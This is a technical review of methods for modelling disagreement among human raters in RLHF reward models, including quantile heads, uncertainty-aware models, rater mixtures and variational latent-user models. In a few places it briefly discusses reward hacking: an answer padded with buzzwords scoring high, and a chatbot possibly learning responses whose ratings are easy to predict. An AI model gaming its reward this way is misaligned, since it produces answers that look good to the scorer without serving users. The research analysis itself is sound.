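With one rating per response, the regressions have to estimate a distribution by pooling responses with similar features. This works if the responses are equally good and their ratings differ only because of who rated them. But suppose two answers to a maths problem have almost the same features, and one contains an error that every rater would notice. The correct answer gets a 1 and the other a 0, so the model predicts a wide distribution for both, even though raters would agree on each. Better features would separate the two answers and remove the spread. Dorka aims to model aleatoric uncertainty, but some of the predicted spread is probably model uncertainty.

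The safety labels are all 0 or 1, so the quantiles that fit them best are also 0 or 1. These quantiles jump from 0 to 1 at a level that depends on how likely an answer is to be labeled "safe", so two peaks in the predicted distribution mean only that the label is hard to predict.

As future work, Dorka proposes training on raw, conflicting labels for the same response to a prompt. Such data would be a much better test of whether quantiles capture conflicting values.

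### Training a cautious chatbot

Dorka's second experiment uses the predicted distributions to make a chatbot avoid very bad answers. The reward is the average of −exp(−λr) over the quantiles r instead of the mean, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on low scores. With λ = 2, a guaranteed score of 0.5 gives a reward of −0.37. An even chance of 0 or 1 has the same mean but gives a reward of only −0.57, about the same as a guaranteed score of 0.28.

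Dorka fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, then used reinforcement learning to train one copy on the mean and another on the exponential utility. The copy trained on the exponential utility scored higher at every quantile from 5 to 25 percent, and the two had similar mean scores. Dorka concludes that the cautious reward produces fewer extremely poor responses without lowering average quality.

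The evidence for this is weak, because the Quantile Reward Model supplied both the rewards in training and the scores in the evaluation. The utility emphasises low quantiles, so we would expect training on it to raise them. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn from this reward without lowering its mean score much, which wasn't guaranteed. But no human raters or independent judge checked whether the answers were bad less often. The chatbot may partly have learned to write responses whose ratings are easy to predict.

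The way the model combines attributes also limits how cautious it is. For the useful answer to a dangerous request, quantile averaging gives a score of 0.5 with no uncertainty, so the utility applies no penalty for risk. A mixture would have received a lower utility, −0.57, in the example above.

### Calibrated intervals

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for predicted quantiles that are too close together or too far apart. Its model also learns quantiles from ratings with the pinball loss, but it handles one attribute at a time, such as helpfulness in HelpSteer. The quantiles divide the scale into intervals that should each contain the same share of ratings. For each response in a held-out set, the method counts how many neighbouring intervals it needs to cover the actual rating, starting from the narrowest block. It then picks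 the number that covers about 90 percent of the held-out ratings and uses it for new responses.

The resulting range covers a new rating at least 90 percent of the time on average, provided that new responses resemble the held-out ones. Pan and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, this coverage holds for almost every individual response. Their proof assumes that each response's ratings have only one peak, so it doesn't apply when raters split into two opposed camps. A single range also summarizes such a split poorly, because it either includes the empty middle or, if one camp is small enough, leaves that camp out.

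In the proposed reinforcement learning method, a wide range reduces a response's influence on training. Pan and colleagues illustrate the need for this with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A long answer full of buzzwords gets a score of 20, which raises the group's average to 9, so training discourages a good answer with a score of 8. If the long answer had a wide range, its score would have little effect on training.

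The abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments test only how well the model predicts ratings. On the half of HelpSteer responses with the narrowest ranges, the model explained 54 percent of the variance in helpfulness ratings, compared with 53 percent for the best other method and 36 percent for an ordinary model on a random half. The ranges therefore help identify responses whose ratings are predictable. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work and warn that the ranges may become unreliable when training moves the chatbot far from the original data.

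### The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model

Lou and colleagues' Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) also learns the spread of its scores from ratings, using HelpSteer2's ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It predicts a normal distribution for each attribute instead of a list of quantiles. Unlike Dorka, Lou and colleagues fine-tune the language model together with the new head.

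They train the head in two ways. Maximum likelihood minimizes

log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²),

where y is the rating and μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation. The second method draws a random score from the bell curve and minimizes its squared distance from the rating. On average, that distance is (μ − y)² + σ².

If similar responses get a 1 half the time and a 5 the other half, both methods learn a mean of 3. Maximum likelihood learns a standard deviation of 2, which matches the ratings. The sampling method does best with a standard deviation of 0, since any randomness adds to the error. Lou and colleagues prove that the sampling method's gradient always pushes the standard deviation down, and they observed values of around 0.01 in practice. The sampling version still ranked responses more accurately than the maximum-likelihood version on the RewardBench benchmark. The URM with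 the best scores therefore predicts almost no spread, so the paper uses the maximum-likelihood version to study uncertainty.

Comparisons again have a minor role. One version of URM has a gating network that learns attribute weights from about 80,000 comparisons while everything else stays frozen, and another uses fixed weights. Both start from reward models that other researchers had already trained on comparisons.

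HelpSteer2 has several raters per response, which should make it a better source of disagreement than HelpSteer, but it filtered out some of that disagreement to make its labels consistent. When the first three raters disagreed strongly about helpfulness, two more rated the response. HelpSteer2 kept the three ratings that agreed most, then dropped about 10 percent of the samples because those ratings were still more than 2 points apart. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first round of collection to 0.79 in the final data, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Better instructions explain part of that rise, but HelpSteer2 acknowledges that some of the differences it filtered out may have been matters of taste. URM also appears to train on one score per attribute for each response, so its variance mainly measures how far scores vary among similar responses.

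**Adding up the attributes.** URM treats the attributes as independent and measures a response's total uncertainty by adding their variances. Disagreement about verbosity therefore counts as much as equal disagreement about helpfulness, even if verbosity hardly affects the final score. Independence is also doubtful, since helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 across HelpSteer2 responses. Most of that must come from differences in quality between responses, but a rater who spots a mistake will probably lower both ratings of the same response too. Dorka's quantile averaging instead assumes that attributes rise and fall together perfectly. Averaging two normally distributed attributes, each with a standard deviation of 1, gives a combined score with a standard deviation of 1 under Dorka's assumption and 0.71 under independence, and the true value is probably between the two.

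Lou and colleagues train an ensemble of three URMs with different random seeds and measure model uncertainty as the largest gap between their scores. In one test, they compared conversations from HelpSteer2 with multiplication problems such as 233 × 6124, which they expected to be unfamiliar to the models. The three models disagreed much more about the multiplication problems, as intended.

The variance predicted by a single URM was also larger for these problems. This counts against the idea that the variance measures differences in human preferences, because the listed multiplication answers are all correct and people who checked them would have nothing to disagree about. The test may also exaggerate the contrast with the familiar examples, which came from the training data and had consistent scores.

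The cause of the uncertainty may not matter much when the goal is to filter out unreliable rewards. Lou and colleagues trained a chatbot with PPO and penalised responses whose reward uncertainty was above a threshold. GPT-4 preferred the chatbot to the starting model 60.2 percent of the time when it was trained without the penalty, and more often at all three thresholds they tried. In another experiment, they trained the chatbot on pairs of its own responses that URM had ranked. Using all the pairs gave poor results, but after they discarded the more uncertain half, training with URM worked better than training with the reward model recommended for that chatbot. Discarding contested responses in this way makes the training data more reliable, but may also remove the examples on which people's values differ.

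### Could quantiles come from comparisons alone?

No published reward model seems to fit quantiles directly to comparisons. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses quantiles to show how a response's reward ranks among the rewards of other responses from the same language model, not to describe a range of opinions about one response.

A developer could train the quantiles directly on comparisons. If each response has 19 evenly spaced quantiles, the developer could treat them as equally likely scores and pair each of response a's scores with each of response b's. The share of these 361 pairs in which a's score is higher would be the predicted chance that a wins, and training would adjust the quantiles so that the predictions match raters' choices. The calculation assumes that the two responses' scores are independent.

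As with the categorical head, only the order of the scores would matter, so the distance between the 10 and 90 percent quantiles would be arbitrary. The count also changes in sudden jumps, so it gives no useful gradient for training. The developer could smooth it by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to each pair of scores and averaging the results, much as PURM does with its samples. But then the spread would depend on how much randomness the formula assumes in raters' choices.

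*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* presents the closest existing method. It predicts a distribution over scores from 1 to 9, so its quantiles are easy to compute. It also assumes independent scores, and comparisons don't set its scale either. A quantile model would still need ratings, preferably several per response, to learn how much people's opinions differ.

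## How do mixture models separate groups of raters?

Unlike quantile regression, a mixture model with K groups of raters can learn from comparisons alone, but it works much better if the dataset records which comparisons came from the same person.

In a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each group has its own scores. The chance that a random rater prefers response a to response b is

P(a preferred to b) = w₁ × L(r₁(a) − r₁(b)) + w₂ × L(r₂(a) − r₂(b)) + …,

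with one term for each group. Here w₁ is the first group's share of raters, r₁ is its reward function, and L is the logistic function.

### What one answer reveals about a rater

Suppose 60 percent of raters score response a 2 points above response b, and the other 40 percent score it 2 points below. Raters in the first group prefer a to b 88.1 percent of the time, and raters in the second group do so 11.9 percent of the time. The pooled rate is 0.6 × 88.1 + 0.4 × 11.9, or 57.6 percent. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a single gap of 0.31 predicts the same rate, so we couldn't detect the groups if each rater answered only once.

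However, a rater's first answer does help predict the second. Of the raters who chose a, 91.7 percent belong to the first group. If another pair splits the groups the same way, a rater who chose a picks the matching response 81.8 percent of the time. If all raters were alike, the figure would still be 57.6 percent. We can see this difference only if the dataset links each rater's two answers.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that choosing a response after learning who the user is can never do worse on average than choosing before. In the example, a chatbot given only the pooled rate should always write response a, which users would prefer 57.6 percent of the time. If it were also given each user's group, it could write the preferred response 88.1 percent of the time.

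### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard algorithm for fitting mixtures. It starts from a guess about the groups and repeats two steps:

1. For each rater, calculate the probability of belonging to each group. This is proportional to the group's share times the probability that its reward function assigns to all of the rater's choices.
2. Set each group's share to the average of these probabilities. Then refit its reward function to all the comparisons, weighting each one by the probability that its rater belongs to the group.

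Suppose every rater compares three pairs, each of which splits the two groups as above. Then 41.1 percent of raters choose the first group's favourite in all three comparisons, 18.1 percent in two, 13.4 percent in one and 27.4 percent in none. If all raters were alike, the figures would be 19.1, 42.2, 31.1 and 7.6 percent. The table shows what EM does from a poor starting guess with unlimited raters.

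| | Share of first group | Gap in first group | Gap in second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| After round 1 | 57.3% | 1.80 | −1.40 |
| After round 2 | 57.8% | 2.06 | −1.73 |
| After round 3 | 58.3% | 2.09 | −1.84 |
| True values | 60% | 2.00 | −2.00 |

Further rounds bring the estimates closer to the true values. With only one answer per rater, EM would stop after the first round, at groups of 54 and 46 percent with gaps of 1.31 and −0.69. Those values reproduce the pooled rate of 57.6 percent exactly, but a different starting guess would lead to different groups that also reproduce it. Two answers per rater aren't enough in this example either, because the model has three unknowns (one share and two gaps) and two answers give only two independent proportions.

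Expectation-maximization (EM) doesn't choose the number of groups, K. An extra group never worsens the best possible fit to the training data, so developers have to choose K using held-out comparisons or outside knowledge.

### Can pooled comparisons identify the groups?

Anonymous comparisons contain more information when raters compare many responses to the same prompt. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models is generically identifiable from the win rates of all pairs among at least five items. "Generically" means that exceptions exist, but randomly drawn scores would almost never produce one.

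With two groups and five items, each group has four free scores, because only the differences between scores matter. Adding the share of one group makes nine unknowns, and the five items provide ten pairwise win rates. Four items would provide only six win rates for seven unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't rule out a second solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry and computer algebra to exclude one. They leave mixtures of more than two groups for future work.

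The exceptions include the earlier case of two equally large groups with exactly opposite tastes. Real groups are unlikely to be exact opposites, but if they come close, small sampling errors in the win rates could cause large errors in the estimated groups. The theorem also doesn't directly cover most preference datasets, which have two responses per prompt instead of five.

Rankings provide more information than pairs, but they can still fail to identify the groups when each rater ranks only some of the responses. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. Half the raters rank them A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. If each rater ranks only three of the responses, the data look the same as if half ranked them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. We can see that raters split evenly over A and B, and over C and D, but not whether those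 who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining response. When a mixture combines K such models, one per group, over a single set of responses, some distinct mixtures produce identical data unless the set has at least 2K responses. Two groups therefore need at least four responses. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) proved the original result in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* and warn researchers to be very careful when interpreting the parameters of a fitted mixture.

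Existing methods do badly at recovering groups from isolated labels. Li, Wang and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF, MiCRo and EM-DPO, the method of Chidambaram and colleagues, on rankings of responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. Each ranking ordered four responses by one of four criteria, such as honesty or helpfulness. The methods matched about 27 percent of rankings to the right criterion, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The test puts MaxMin-RLHF at a disadvantage because it normally combines all the answers from one rater.

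MoPLEx itself reached 70.9 percent. It fits a Plackett-Luce mixture to the whole ranking and adds responses from a language model, which it assumes are worse than the ranked ones. The paper proves that extra responses can make the groups identifiable, but the proof relies on rankings in which any response can come near the top. In the training data, the generated responses always come last and nobody has judged them.

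MoPLEx also matched 57.1 percent of comparisons, each between only two responses, to the correct one of 12 demographic profiles. If the profiles were equally common and judged the same kinds of pairs, no method could be right more than 17 percent (2/12) of the time, because a single choice between two responses can point to at most two profiles. The prompts or responses must therefore contain clues about the profile. A real dataset in which everyone judged the same responses wouldn't have these clues.

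### MaxMin-RLHF

MaxMin-RLHF avoids much of this difficulty by using rater identities. Chakraborty and colleagues fit its reward functions with a "hard" version of EM, which assigns each rater to the single group whose reward function best predicts all of that rater's choices.

In the example with three answers per rater, hard assignment would put about 4 percent of raters in the wrong group and slightly exaggerate the gaps, estimating them as 2.17 and −2.10. With one answer per rater, it would put everyone who chose *a* in one group and everyone who chose *b* in the other, which would look like complete polarisation. Hard assignment is therefore safe only when each rater has given plenty of answers.

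Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on 60 raters simulated by GPT-4, 30 from each of two groups with different preferences. After four rounds, the algorithm had put every rater in the right group. However, the researchers had created clear-cut groups and set K to 2 in advance, knowing there were two.

They also showed how training a single reward model on all raters affects a minority. The table gives the model's accuracy on each group's choices as the first group's share of raters grows.

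| Ratio of first group to second | Accuracy on first group | Accuracy on second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF then trains one chatbot for all groups. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the chatbot with PPO to raise that reward. In three tests judged by the second group's preferences, this chatbot beat the starting model 56 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 45 to 46 percent for a chatbot trained with a single reward model on 10:1 data.

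This comparison probably overstates the benefit, because MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its reward functions from groups of equal size. Compared with a single reward model trained on 1:1 data, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage for the second group was 2 to 8 percentage points. With only 50 test prompts, differences of that size could be due to chance.

A more basic problem is that comparisons don't determine which group is worst off. Suppose a chatbot can write x or y. The first group scores them 2 and 0, and the second scores them 0 and 2. Maximising the lower of the two expected rewards means writing each response half the time. Adding 3 to both of the first group's scores doesn't change that group's choices, but the second group is now always worse off, so the chatbot should always write y. Developers need to set a zero point for each group, for example by giving the starting model's responses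 an average score of zero. Even then, they have to assume that one point means the same to both groups.

The objective also ignores group size. This protects minorities, as intended, but a spurious group found by a poorly identified mixture could then determine how the chatbot behaves.

### MiCRo

MiCRo works without rater identities. Shen and colleagues attach K linear heads to a frozen reward model. A small network called a router uses the prompt to assign each head a weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the weighted average of the probabilities that the heads assign to the rater's choice.

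Gradient descent on this loss works much like EM. It scales each head's update by the probability that the comparison came from that head, given the rater's choice. An added penalty pushes the weights to be more equal so that no single head dominates.

Letting the weights depend on the prompt makes the mixture harder to identify. Two heads with gaps of 2 and −2 can reproduce any win rate between 11.9 and 88.1 percent if the router adjusts their weights. So when the win rate differs between prompts, we can't tell from that alone whether the groups' opinions changed or their shares did.

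The heads in the experiments represent criteria, not groups of people. Shen and colleagues trained the model on a mix of judgments about separate attributes, such as clarity and creativity, without giving the model the attribute for each comparison. One head then predicted every test comparison on clarity correctly but only 33 percent of those on creativity, while another got 9 percent right on clarity and 86 percent on creativity. This shows that the method can separate conflicting criteria when the data contain them, but not that it would find groups of raters who disagree.

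The researchers used five heads for a dataset with five attributes and ten for one with nine. Too few heads reduced accuracy, but extra heads did little harm because the router gave them low weights. When there are many heads, the researchers suggest merging those whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data.

A second stage trains the router to weight the heads according to a user's stated wishes. It uses about 50 comparisons per attribute, each with a written criterion, such as a request for instructions that are easy to follow. The Hedge algorithm multiplies each head's weight by exp(−loss/τ), where τ is a temperature, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The router then learns to predict these new weights from the prompt and the criterion.

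With τ = 1, this is the same calculation as the first step of EM. If two heads start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 88.1 and 11.9 percent to the rater's choice, those become their new weights. But the paper sets τ to 0.001 or 0.0001. At 0.001, a head that assigns the choice a probability of 60 percent gets about 20 million times the weight of one that assigns it 59 percent. In practice, the router learns which head most often predicts best for each kind of request.

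After this step, MiCRo was more accurate on average than a single reward model. But it requires users to state what they want, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real users often only imply it.

### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Anonymous comparisons can't reveal the true groups of raters, so *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) aims only to find a small set of weighted reward functions that together match how raters split on each pair of responses. If 57.6 percent of raters prefer a to b, the functions that score a higher than b should have a total weight of 0.576. The paper calls this pairwise calibration and measures the error as the average squared difference between the share of raters and the total weight.

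The method doesn't need rater identities, but it needs several raters for each pair of responses to provide vote shares to match. The reward functions may not correspond to real groups. In the example with four responses, both pairs of rankings are perfectly calibrated on every comparison, but only one pair describes the actual raters.

A small set of reward functions can be enough. If a developer could pick k raters at random and copy their reward functions, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of raters who prefer a. This is at most 0.01 for 25 raters. Halpern and colleagues prove a similar result, in which the number of functions needed is proportional to 1 divided by the permitted error. Finding a suitable set is harder, because nobody observes the raters' reward functions. They also prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt,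 no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for one prompt with known vote shares.

The practical method therefore builds the set one function at a time. It trains the first reward model to match the vote shares and each later one to correct the remaining error. If 70 percent of raters prefer a but every current function scores a above b, the next model learns to score b higher. After each addition, the method recalculates all the weights. Developers can choose K by stopping when the error on held-out data no longer falls.

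Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, one of which used automated scores instead of human raters. Sets of two to four models had a lower error on new prompts than any single reward function could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at around six models.

That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because a single function has to assign all the votes to one response, so its error is large whenever raters disagree. A reward function and its exact opposite, each with a weight of one half, predict a 50-50 split for every pair and contain no information about raters. Yet a short calculation shows that this set beats the best single function whenever the average majority is below 75 percent, as it is in MultiPref (63 percent) and HelpSteer2 (74 percent). The result on the Reddit TL;DR summaries, where the average majority is 84 percent, is better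 evidence that the method learns something about how people disagree. A comparison with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's predicted probabilities would also have been informative, since a single score gap can match the vote share for any one pair.

The reward functions in each set rank responses differently, so some of them might be extreme. To address this concern, the paper defines an outlier as a function that disagrees with a random rater more than β times as often as the best single function does, plus a margin. It proves that outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight and that removing them increases the error by a limited amount.

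This guarantee is weak when raters disagree often. In MultiPref, even the best function disagrees with raters about 37 percent of the time. With β = 3, an outlier would have to disagree with raters more than 111 percent of the time, which is impossible. With a smaller β, the theorem allows outliers to hold more than half the weight.

Pairwise calibration also doesn't ensure that the functions match raters' favourites among three or more responses. Developers would need to collect richer labels for that, such as best-of-three choices.

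### Shared reward dimensions

A model can give each rater different weights on the same features instead of sorting raters into groups. In Barreto and colleagues' design, a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of features that the model learns from all raters. Training requires knowing which rater made each comparison, because each rater has a separate set of weights. For a new user, the model keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, using a simple logistic regression on a few of that user's comparisons.

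A mixture is the special case in which only K different sets of weights exist. With shared features, developers choose the number of features instead of the number of groups. But the individual features aren't identifiable. A model with one feature for length and another for warmth makes the same predictions as a model that uses their sum and difference, once we adjust everyone's weights. The model can therefore predict a person's preferences correctly even if no single feature has a clear meaning.

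Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model's average training loss can differ from its loss in the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound stays above zero however many comparisons each one makes. For a fixed number of labels, it is lowest when every label comes from a new rater. The bound concerns only how well the sample represents the population, which requires many raters. Developers also need several answers from each rater to learn that person's weights, which is why one answer per rater wasn't enough in the two-group example.

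PAL, a 2024 framework by Chen and colleagues, also uses shared dimensions. Halpern and colleagues place it among methods that train reward models for groups of people, and warn that such methods can have too little data for each group.

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) find shared dimensions of preference without using rater identities. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected response's internal features from the chosen response's. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most, and treat each direction as a reward function. To adapt to a new preference, they test the top 100 directions on 5 to 15 example comparisons and give more weight to those that predict the examples well.

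These directions show how responses differ, which isn't necessarily what raters disagree about. If some responses are much longer than others, length could dominate the first direction even if no rater cares about it. The paper tries to link the directions to Bradley-Terry training, but its derivation leaves the sign of a constant unspecified. The constant is −1/4, and with that value the resulting equation's only solution is weights of zero.

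The method works in practice, but most of the improvement seems to come from having a few examples of what the user wants. On tests of five preferences, including humor and scientific rigor, a single reward head on a small model was 71.4 percent accurate, and the adapted principal directions were 90.0 percent accurate. Randomly chosen directions, adapted with the same five examples per preference, were 84.8 percent accurate.

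## How do variational latent-user models infer an individual's preferences?

A variational latent-user model represents each user with a vector of numbers, z, rather than sorting users into a few groups. It trains a network to estimate z from a few of that user's comparisons. The main example is Variational Preference Learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues. The numbers in z have no predefined meanings. They acquire them during training because a user's earlier choices help predict later ones.

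VPL therefore needs to know which comparisons came from the same person. Poddar and colleagues consider this easy to record when raters answer questions in batches. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues object in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) that rater identities are often missing or anonymised.

### The training objective

VPL trains two networks together. The encoder takes several comparisons by one user and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in z. The reward head takes a response and a value of z and outputs a score r. Given z, the user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula:

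P(a preferred to b | z) = L(r(a, z) − r(b, z)),

where L is the logistic function. Ideally, training would make the users' actual choices as probable as possible. But nobody observes z, so the exact probability of a user's choices is an average over every possible z:

P(choices) = ∫ P(choices | z) p(z) dz.

The prior p(z) is the distribution of z before the user has answered anything, usually a standard normal distribution for each number in z. If users fell into two discrete groups, the integral would be a sum of two terms. In VPL's language experiments, z has 512 or 1,024 numbers and a neural network produces the scores, so the integral has no closed form. Approximating it on a grid with only two values for each number would need at least 2⁵¹² points.

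VPL instead maximizes a quantity that is much easier to estimate:

average of log P(choice | z) − β × KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z) is the bell curve that the encoder outputs for this user, and the average is over values of z drawn from it. The first term is high when the encoder's estimate of the user helps the reward head predict the user's choices. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior, multiplied by a weight β. For one number in z with a standard bell-curve prior, the divergence is

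½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

This penalty is 0 if μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 0.82 if μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, so a specific, confident estimate gets a larger penalty than a vague one. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising quirks of the training users. It also keeps all users' vectors in the same region, so the reward head is more likely to work on a new user's vector.

When β = 1, the objective is never higher than the logarithm of the exact probability, so researchers call it the evidence lower bound. It equals that logarithm when the encoder outputs the distribution given by Bayes' rule.

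### The language model version

For chatbot responses, VPL works as follows:

1. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of features, taken from the last token. Poddar and colleagues compute these features once and keep them fixed.
2. A small network combines the features of the chosen and rejected responses into one vector for each comparison.
3. A self-attention layer, which lets the network weigh the comparisons against each other, combines these vectors into the mean and standard deviation of z.
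4. The model draws a value of z and joins it to the features of a new response.
5. The reward head turns the result into a score.

With larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues found that they also had to vary the context, which is the set of comparisons given to the encoder. They made four or eight copies of each comparison that the model had to predict and gave each copy a different context from the same user. In the Llama 2 experiments, each context had 8 comparisons drawn from a set of 16, which allows 12,870 different contexts. Varying the context presumably stops the encoder from relying on particular combinations of questions.

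A new user has to answer questions from the fixed set of 16 before the model can adapt. Poddar and colleagues hope to replace these questions with preferences that users express in ordinary conversation. Their users were also simulated. In the UltraFeedback-P dataset, each user judges responses by a single attribute, such as honesty or helpfulness, using scores from GPT-4.

### Distributions for a population and for one user

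Drawing z from the prior simulates a random member of the population. Each draw fixes a complete reward function, so scoring many responses with the same z gives one simulated person's scores for all of them. In the second town described earlier, where people have opposite preferences between X and Y, one number in z could determine which answer the reward head scores higher.

However, the spread of scores for a single response is not identifiable, because the reward head can use a different zero point for each z.

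Drawing z from the encoder's output instead shows how much uncertainty remains about one user. But that output is a bell curve, which can be the wrong shape. If a user's answers fit two kinds of people equally well, the correct distribution has two peaks, and a bell curve must either give weight to the unlikely values between them or miss one of them.

In principle, VPL separates the three causes of a wide score distribution fairly well. Differences between users appear as variation in the latent variable z across the population, uncertainty about one user appears as the width of the distribution the encoder outputs, and the Bradley-Terry formula accounts for inconsistency in each person's choices.

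In practice, this depends on β, which Poddar and colleagues set to 0.0001 for Pets, a small synthetic dataset, and to 0 for UltraFeedback-P. With β = 0, nothing keeps the encoder's outputs close to the prior, so a value drawn from the prior may not resemble any real user's vector. A developer could draw from the training users' vectors instead. Setting β to 0 also leaves nothing to keep the encoder's output distribution wide. Random variation in z usually makes predictions worse, so training will tend to remove it, as it does in the sampling version of the Uncertainty-aware Reward Model. A narrow distribution would then be poor evidence that the model has inferred the user's preferences accurately.

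### Putting users on one scale

Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards on very different scales. They attribute this to comparisons containing no information about scale, and give the example of one reward function that scores two responses 100 and 50 and another that scores them 50 and 0. But those two functions differ by a shift of 50, not by scale. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, comparisons do contain information about scale, because larger reward gaps predict more consistent choices.

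A better explanation may be that some of the simulated users were perfectly consistent. In a maze task, for example, each user preferred whichever position was closer to their goal. Once a model ranks such a user's options correctly, multiplying all the scores by 10 always lowers the loss, so the final scale depends mostly on when training stops.

This matters when developers train one chatbot or robot for all users and give it z as an input, since users with larger rewards could dominate the training. VPL's solution is to replace a response's score with its average chance of winning:

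reward(a, z) = average over other responses b of P(a preferred to b | z).

Suppose one user's scores for three responses are 0, 1 and 2, and another's are 0, 10 and 20. Each response's average chance of beating the other two is 0.19, 0.50 and 0.81 for the first user, and 0, 0.50 and 1 for the second. The second user's scores cover a range 10 times as wide as the first's, but the second user's win probabilities cover a range only 1.6 times as wide.

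The new reward is a Borda count for one user and discards much of the information about how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example with only two responses, the new rewards make the benefit to each low-income student about twice as large as the harm to each other student, rather than ten times as large. Mentioning Pell Grants would again look harmful when averaged over all students. This doesn't matter if the chatbot adapts to each student, but it would mislead a developer who used these rewards to choose one response for everyone.

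In the maze task, win probabilities led to better performance than raw scores or two simpler corrections, which divided each user's scores by that user's average or maximum score. Poddar and colleagues didn't test win probabilities on chatbots, because their language experiments covered only the reward model.

### Choosing questions for a new user

Some questions reveal little about a user because everyone answers them the same way. VPL looks for more useful ones in four steps:

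1. Sample many small sets of comparisons from the dataset, with two to eight comparisons in each.
2. Run the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each set. Two questions have 4 patterns and eight have 256.
3. Calculate the mutual information between the answers and z, which measures how much the answers should narrow down z on average.
4. Ask new users the set with the highest value.

A set of questions scores well if different answers lead the encoder to narrow distributions that are far apart. The calculation makes the doubtful assumption that every pattern of answers is equally likely. If all users prefer birds to rabbits, asking them to choose between the two doesn't help tell them apart. But the calculation still gives half the weight to users who prefer rabbits, and the encoder could output almost anything for an answer it never saw in training.

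In simulated control tasks, asking the selected questions worked as well as asking at least twice as many random ones. Poddar and colleagues didn't test this method on language models. They choose the set once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions regardless of their first answers.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) builds on VPL to infer a person's values from survey answers, choosing each question based on the previous answers. It then uses the inferred vector to adjust a language model so that it answers as that person would. After each answer, VISTA draws 64 possible values of z from the encoder's current distribution and uses them to estimate which remaining question would reveal most about the answers it needs to predict. This is more direct than choosing questions to reduce uncertainty about z, because some of that uncertainty may not affect those answers.

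VISTA stops asking questions when the best remaining one is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the first one did. On data from US and UK respondents to the World Values Survey, it stopped after about 8 of 131 questions and kept 94 percent of the accuracy gained from a person's full set of answers. It did less well on PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, where it asked roughly a quarter of the available questions and kept 62 percent of the gain.

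### Wrong answers

People sometimes misread a question or choose carelessly. To simulate this, Poddar and colleagues took a trained model and flipped some of the answers in each user's context. With 25 percent of the answers flipped, VPL still predicted preferences better than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and the distributional models of Siththaranjan and colleagues. With 50 percent flipped, the answers contained no information about the user, and VPL did about as well as Bradley-Terry.

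Longer contexts made the model more robust. To see why, suppose there are two types of user who disagree on every question, as in the two-user version of UltraFeedback-P. If 25 percent of a user's answers are wrong and we guess the user's type from the majority, we will be right 75 percent of the time with two answers, 84 percent with four and 93 percent with eight.

These errors were random, and longer contexts would not help with systematic ones.

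### Posterior collapse

The most serious problem with VPL is that training can produce a reward head that doesn't use z. The encoder then gives every user nearly the same distribution, and the model becomes an ordinary reward model with a single score per response. This problem, called posterior collapse, is well documented in variational autoencoders, the family of models on which VPL is based (*λ-VAE*, 2026). *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) was apparently the first paper to report it in preference learning. Kalra and colleagues later observed it in simulated control tasks.

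One possible cause is that the training loss penalizes storing information in z. In the earlier example of two groups with a 60-40 split, knowing a rater's group reduces the average loss on one comparison by 0.32, from 0.68 to 0.36. But encoding the group in z adds at least 0.67 to the average divergence. With β = 1, encoding it lowers the total loss only if the model uses the same z to predict at least three comparisons. The language version of VPL predicts one at a time, so with β = 1 its loss would be lower if it ignored the user.

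Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, also blame the divergence term. They train on data that stays on each user's device and find that the term dominates when each device has few comparisons.

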